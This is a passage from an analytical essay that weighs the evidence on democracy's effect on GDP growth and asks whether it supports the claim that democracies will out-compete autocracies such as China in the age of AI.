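The most direct challenge to the 2019 result is *Curse of Democracy* (Narita and Sudo, 2021), which concludes that democracy reduced GDP growth in a more recent period, 2001 to 2020, through lower investment and trade. Its median estimate is that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy, roughly a typical country's distance from the world average, lowers growth by 2 percentage points a year. Over 20 years, that would leave a country about a third poorer than it would otherwise have been.

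They compare more democratic countries with less democratic ones, whereas the 2019 study follows countries that change regime. They use five sets of instruments, such as death rates among European settlers in the colonial period and whether a country inherited British law. This design assumes that colonial history affected recent growth only through democracy.

That is hard to believe, and Narita and Sudo acknowledge weaknesses in the instruments. Settlers and legal systems also influenced education, property rights, trade and industry. As a check, they apply the same method to 1981–2000, since a fault in the instruments should distort the results for those years too. This is sensible, but it can't detect a problem that began later. The rise in commodity prices in the 2000s, for example, helped some former colonies much more than others. Narita and Sudo also weight countries by GDP, so a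 few large economies influence the result far more than most countries do.

Misreported GDP alone could have produced a negative result, but a later version of the paper, *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (Narita 2025), makes this explanation less likely. It finds that democracy also slowed the growth of night-time light, which governments can't easily fake. It also uses methods that allow some of the instruments to be invalid, but these still need enough valid ones, and instruments that all come from the distant past could easily share a flaw. Narita suggests that many democracies have recently turned towards populism and protectionism, which reduced trade and investment.

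Studies that follow countries over time show little sign of a reversal up to 2010. In Eberhardt's exercise, the main estimate is 21.2 with data up to 2010, 12.5 with data up to 1999 and only 1.2 with data up to 1991. If democratization had become harmful after 2000, leaving out the later years should have raised the estimate. But the later years may raise the estimate simply because they allow time for the benefits of the early 1990s democratizations to appear. The data up to 2010 also cover only half of Narita's period.

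Both results could be right, because they measure different things. Long-established democracies may have grown slowly after 2000, perhaps because of the financial crisis or their own policies, while newly democratic countries still grew faster than they would have under their old regimes. Narita's findings are better evidence about how democracies as a group have performed in this century than about what happens to a country when it democratizes.

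### The estimates compared

The table gives the long-run effects on the level of GDP per capita. It leaves out Narita's results, which concern yearly growth.

| Study | Main change | Long-run effect, in log points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | None (main equation) | 21.2 | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Corrects estimator bias, 1987–2009 | 25.2 to 26.5 | Yes |
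| Czarnowske and Stammann | Adds one to three worldwide shocks with different effects on each country | 12.3 to 18.5 | Yes |
| Eberhardt | Estimates a separate effect for each country | About 6 to 10 | Mostly, at the 10 percent level |
| Pesaran and Smith | Lets countries respond differently to world technology | 4.3 to 5.9 | No, or only marginally |

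## Whether the finding answers the claim about AI

Getting from the 2019 study to a forecast about AI takes three premises:

1. Democratization raised GDP per capita between 1960 and 2010.
2. Whatever caused those gains will still operate when AI is advanced.
3. What holds for the average democratization also holds for rivalry between large powers.

The conclusion would be that autocracies with AI will not outperform democracies. The evidence for the first premise is fairly good, although several later estimates of the gain from democracy are much smaller and one line of research finds that it reversed after 2000. The other two premises need separate evidence because the paper's data stop in 2010. Even together, the premises don't establish the conclusion, because democracy's old advantages could survive while AI gives autocracies a new and larger one.

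Few writers seem to make this argument explicitly. In a 2022 Project Syndicate column on China and AI, Acemoglu wrote about innovation and central control but didn't mention the 20 percent estimate. Von Knebel connects the estimate with AI, but treats it as an advantage that democracies have had so far and that automation could take away.

### What produced the gains

To find out how democracy raises GDP, Acemoglu and colleagues replaced GDP in their main equation with other outcomes. They controlled for past GDP and past values of each outcome.

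| Outcome | Long-run effect of democratization | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of GDP | +9.1 | 4.3 |
| Tax revenue as a share of GDP | +16.1 | 6.7 |
| Primary school enrolment | +21.9 | 7.6 |
| Secondary school enrolment | +19.0 | 8.6 |
| Child mortality | −34.3 | 10.7 |
| Trade as a share of GDP | +5.4 | 5.3 |
| TFP | −2.9 | 3.9 |

*Effects in log points, from Acemoglu and colleagues' main method.*

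Democratization lowers child mortality by about 29 percent, makes riots and revolts about 12 percentage points less likely in a given year, and raises a country's score on a 100-point index of economic reform by 5.6 points. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that some of these changes could be results of growth as well as causes, and call their findings on how democracy raises growth less clear-cut than their main result.

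TFP is the exception, because none of the three estimates is distinguishable from zero. The main method gives a small negative effect, and the two methods that use regional waves give −12.7 and +7.5. The study therefore provides no evidence that democracy raises productivity. It does not rule out such an effect either, since the data cover only 107 countries and the highest estimate is compatible with a gain of nearly 20 log points.

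This matters because successful innovation should raise TFP. The study therefore gives little support to the view that democracies will out-innovate autocracies in AI. The clearest gains it finds are in taxes, schooling and health, where a poor country has the most room to improve.

A rough calculation suggests that investment explains only part of the estimated gain in GDP. In a standard growth model where capital has a weight of one third, raising the investment share by 9.1 log points eventually raises GDP by about half as much, or 4.6, compared with an estimated long-run gain of 21. If TFP doesn't change, most of the remainder presumably comes from a healthier and better-educated workforce. One of the regional-wave methods gives an investment effect of 25.5, in which case schooling and health would account for less of the gain, but investment still wouldn't account for all of it.

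Some evidence points the other way. *How does democracy cause growth?* (Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt, 2023) estimates a separate effect for each country, using Varieties of Democracy ratings of political institutions for 1949 to 2018. It finds little benefit in the first 15 years for liberal democracies, which combine elections with civil rights and limits on the executive. The gain then keeps rising and reaches about 40 percent after 50 years. The paper describes this as a permanent increase in growth of around 0.8 percent a year.

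If democracy made people more innovative, one would expect a permanent increase, whereas better schools and more investment would be more likely to raise GDP only once. But Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt don't test innovation directly, and their result depends on where they draw the line between democracies and other countries. With a looser definition of democracy, closer to the one in the 2019 study, the gain is about 20 percent after 30 years and disappears in the very long run.

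They also compare individual institutions. Clean elections help within a decade and keep helping. Freedom of expression takes much longer to help, and the benefit of a legislature that can investigate the executive grows slowly. Independent courts and the rule of law help early on, but the effect fades after several decades. These results bear on Wright's argument that AI lets a government control its citizens without making them poorer. Cheaper surveillance lowers the cost of silencing people, but it doesn't replace whatever free expression contributed to growth. A government that silences its critics may therefore still lose some growth, though it might not notice for decades.

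### If educated workers become less necessary

Von Knebel's argument addresses the channels where the 2019 study finds some of its largest effects. Democracies have educated more of their people, and educated people have made economies more productive. If AI can do much of their work, a country needs fewer educated people. Von Knebel grants that a shortage of talent still holds back AI development, but points out that a country can have enough AI engineers without educating everyone else.

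Democracies might not keep their growth advantage through innovation either. Von Knebel cites one study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies generally less innovative, and two others that found no link. If AI systems eventually do most of the inventing, von Knebel sees no obvious reason they would invent more in a democracy.

Von Knebel's political argument is that automation removes rulers' reasons to share power, and that rulers also have more to lose from redistribution if inequality rises. They might still provide services to keep people content, as the Gulf monarchies do. Automation could therefore reduce the number of democracies without changing democracy's effect on growth, so a reader can accept the political argument and still think the 20 percent gain will last.

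Acemoglu agrees with part of this. In a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said that prosperity was widely shared after the Second World War because companies had to hire more workers to expand, and competition for workers raised wages. With automation, a company can now expand while laying people off. His point was about who benefits from growth rather than how fast GDP grows, but he and von Knebel both assume that democracy's success depended on the value of ordinary workers.

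The best reply is that schooling was only one of the channels through which democracy raised growth. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that democracies are also more likely to pass reforms that powerful insiders would otherwise block. An automated economy would still have insiders, because somebody has to decide who may build a data centre, which companies get electricity and credit, and whether a newcomer may compete with the ruler's friends. If most income comes from machines, control over them becomes more valuable, and an autocrat has more reason to give it to loyal supporters.

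There is less evidence for this reply than for the schooling channel. The effect on the reform index is only borderline significant with the main method, although it rises to more than 20 points with the two methods that use regional waves. The reply also assumes that democracies will keep restraining their own insiders. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, worries that they won't. He points to American companies that lobby for rules to protect themselves from competitors and use noncompete clauses to stop employees from taking their knowledge elsewhere.

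### AI innovation in China

AI could also give autocracies a new advantage. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines data on local unrest, police purchases and the software that AI companies registered with the government.

The researchers first looked at whether the technology helps the regime. Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. That doesn't show that the technology worked, so the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that normally encourages unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already bought more of this technology. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that surveillance was responsible rather than local wealth or a general enthusiasm for technology.

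Next they looked at whether repression helps the industry. Two years after winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, companies were producing about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent that included software for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to begin exporting than companies whose first contract came from another part of the government in an area with similar unrest. Companies without contracts didn't seem to lose out.

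Access to data is part of the explanation. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compares companies with police contracts in areas with many surveillance cameras to companies with police contracts in areas with few. A company can use the footage, or algorithms trained on it, to make products for shops as well as for the police. Over three years, companies with contracts in areas with many cameras developed about two more commercial products than the others. Both groups worked for the police, so money and political connections are less likely to explain the difference. This supports Zhang's argument that access to state data helps AI companies in authoritarian countries.

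*AI-tocracy* also suggests why an autocrat might leave such companies alone. Entrepreneurs under autocracy usually worry that the government will seize what they build. But a ruler who needs a steady supply of surveillance technology has an interest in keeping its makers in business.

But facial recognition is close to a best case for this argument, because it directly helps a regime stay in power. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that many technologies don't do this. They describe the new products as mostly small inventions, and can't tell whether the boom in facial recognition drew resources away from other kinds of AI. They also don't claim that repression is the main source of Chinese innovation in AI. Street-camera footage is also much less useful for training language models than for training facial recognition.

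Chatham House makes a broader case for Chinese innovation. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index, overtaking France, Germany and Japan, and its companies are competitive or dominant in electric cars, clean energy and commercial drones. Chatham House attributes this to a government that kept political control but let scientists and businesspeople travel and join global research networks. It acknowledges the critics' point that this innovation has yet to raise productivity, which is also the weakness in the 2019 study's case for democratic innovation.

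#### The case against central control

Frey argues that central control works well when a country is catching up and knows what it needs to build, but badly when nobody knows which idea will succeed. The Soviet Union put the first person in space and then fell behind in computing, where Silicon Valley's many competing companies could try more ideas than the planned technology city of Zelenograd. Frey writes that in China, licences and credit increasingly go to politically reliable companies, officials with patent targets encourage many low-value patents, and provinces experiment less than they used to.

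Frey's history is less useful as an argument about democracy, because two of its main examples of countries that caught up and then stalled, Japan and France, were democracies. These cases suggest that the danger comes from concentrating decisions in a few hands, which can happen in a democracy and which an autocracy can partly avoid. Acemoglu makes a more direct case for democracy in *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026). He argues that democracy allows the experimentation that complicated problems require, and that solutions imposed from above will ultimately fail.

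Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, considered both the data advantage and the drawbacks of authoritarian rule. They concluded, mainly from the Chinese case, that authoritarian institutions still harm innovation, other things being equal. They left open whether, in a race for leadership in AI, that harm would outweigh the advantage of a country whose companies have far more data.

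Acemoglu was more confident in 2022. In Project Syndicate, he called the idea that AI would let China dominate "always suspect", because nobody could assume that AI would be the main source of economic advantage, that Beijing would keep allowing good research, or that privacy laws seriously held back Western companies. He wrote that after the government cracked down on Alibaba, Tencent and others in 2021, Chinese companies concentrated on pleasing the authorities. He also described his research with Jie Zhou and David Yang, a co-author of *AI-tocracy*. They found that Chinese academics choose topics to please their deans and heads of department, and that the quality of their work seems to suffer.

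That column also said that China lagged behind the leading companies in AI. In September 2025, in Mounk's *Daron Acemoglu on How States Succeed*, Acemoglu said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a model to rival those of OpenAI and Anthropic on a "shoestring budget". He called this a big engineering achievement and expected more like it, but still thought that political interference would waste capital and distort research. DeepSeek complicates his argument because it shows that a company in an autocracy can compete near the frontier. But Frey counts it among the companies without strong political connections, so its success is weak evidence for state direction.

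### From the average country to the United States and China

A gain of 20 percent over 25 years is only about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Whether AI could outweigh this depends on how much growth it brings and how unevenly that growth is divided between autocracies and democracies.

Acemoglu and the economist Tyler Cowen discussed the likely size of the effect in a July 2026 episode of Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. Cowen noted that American productivity growth rose by at least half a percentage point during the computer boom of the late 1990s, and said he would be shocked if AI did less. Acemoglu, who had predicted a very small effect in 2024, said he would now raise his estimate, "but not radically". He expected a year or two of very rapid growth within an unremarkable decade, partly because businesses were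 slow to get useful applications.

If AI adds half a point to annual growth everywhere, the gap between democracies and autocracies stays the same. To cancel a democratic advantage of 0.7 points, AI would have to add 1.2 points in autocracies, nearly two and a half times as much as in democracies, and keep doing so for 25 years. But if AI added 5 points a year in democracies, far more than Cowen or Acemoglu expects, it would have to add only 5.7 points in autocracies, or about 15 percent more. The 2019 finding is therefore a much better answer to the claim about AI if AI resembles earlier technologies than if it transforms growth. With Pesaran and Smith's lower estimate of democracy's effect, AI would have to add only about a quarter of a point a year more in autocracies than in democracies in either case.

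An average effect is also hard to apply to the United States and China. Neither country changed regime between 1960 and 2010, so they enter the estimate only as comparisons for countries that did. The main equation does not weight countries by population, so a transition in a country of one million people counts as much as one in a country of 100 million. It also compares each country with how it would have done under the other type of regime. If the result applied to China, it would mean that China would be richer as a democracy, but an autocratic China could still grow faster than the United States. China's economy grew by over 8 percent a year between 1980 and 2019.

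Rivalry also depends on total resources, while the 2019 study measures income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it can match American GDP with about a quarter of the income per person. According to Chatham House, it already has by some measures. Acemoglu told Mounk that he didn't expect China to reach American or German income levels soon, and that he wasn't sure it would reach even Portugal's. Even if he is right, China could remain rich enough in total to compete in AI.

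As of December 2026, the strongest public AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open models, meaning those with downloadable weights, are Chinese. In Conversations with Tyler, Cowen mentioned a claim that open models were only nine months behind the best proprietary ones. He called the figure debatable but thought the gap was not large, and noted that many large American companies use open models from China. So some of the benefit of Chinese AI goes to the American economy.

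The length of this gap is not a good test of whether autocracy helps or hinders AI development, because the two countries differ in too many other ways. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese companies under any government. China has a very large supply of engineers, but Acemoglu traces this to a tradition of selecting talented people for state service that is more than a thousand years old, so it isn't entirely due to the present regime. A follower can also learn from the leader's models, which shortens the lag without showing that the follower could lead. The 2019 study could average out such differences across 122 democratizations, whereas this comparison covers only two countries, neither of which has changed its form of government.
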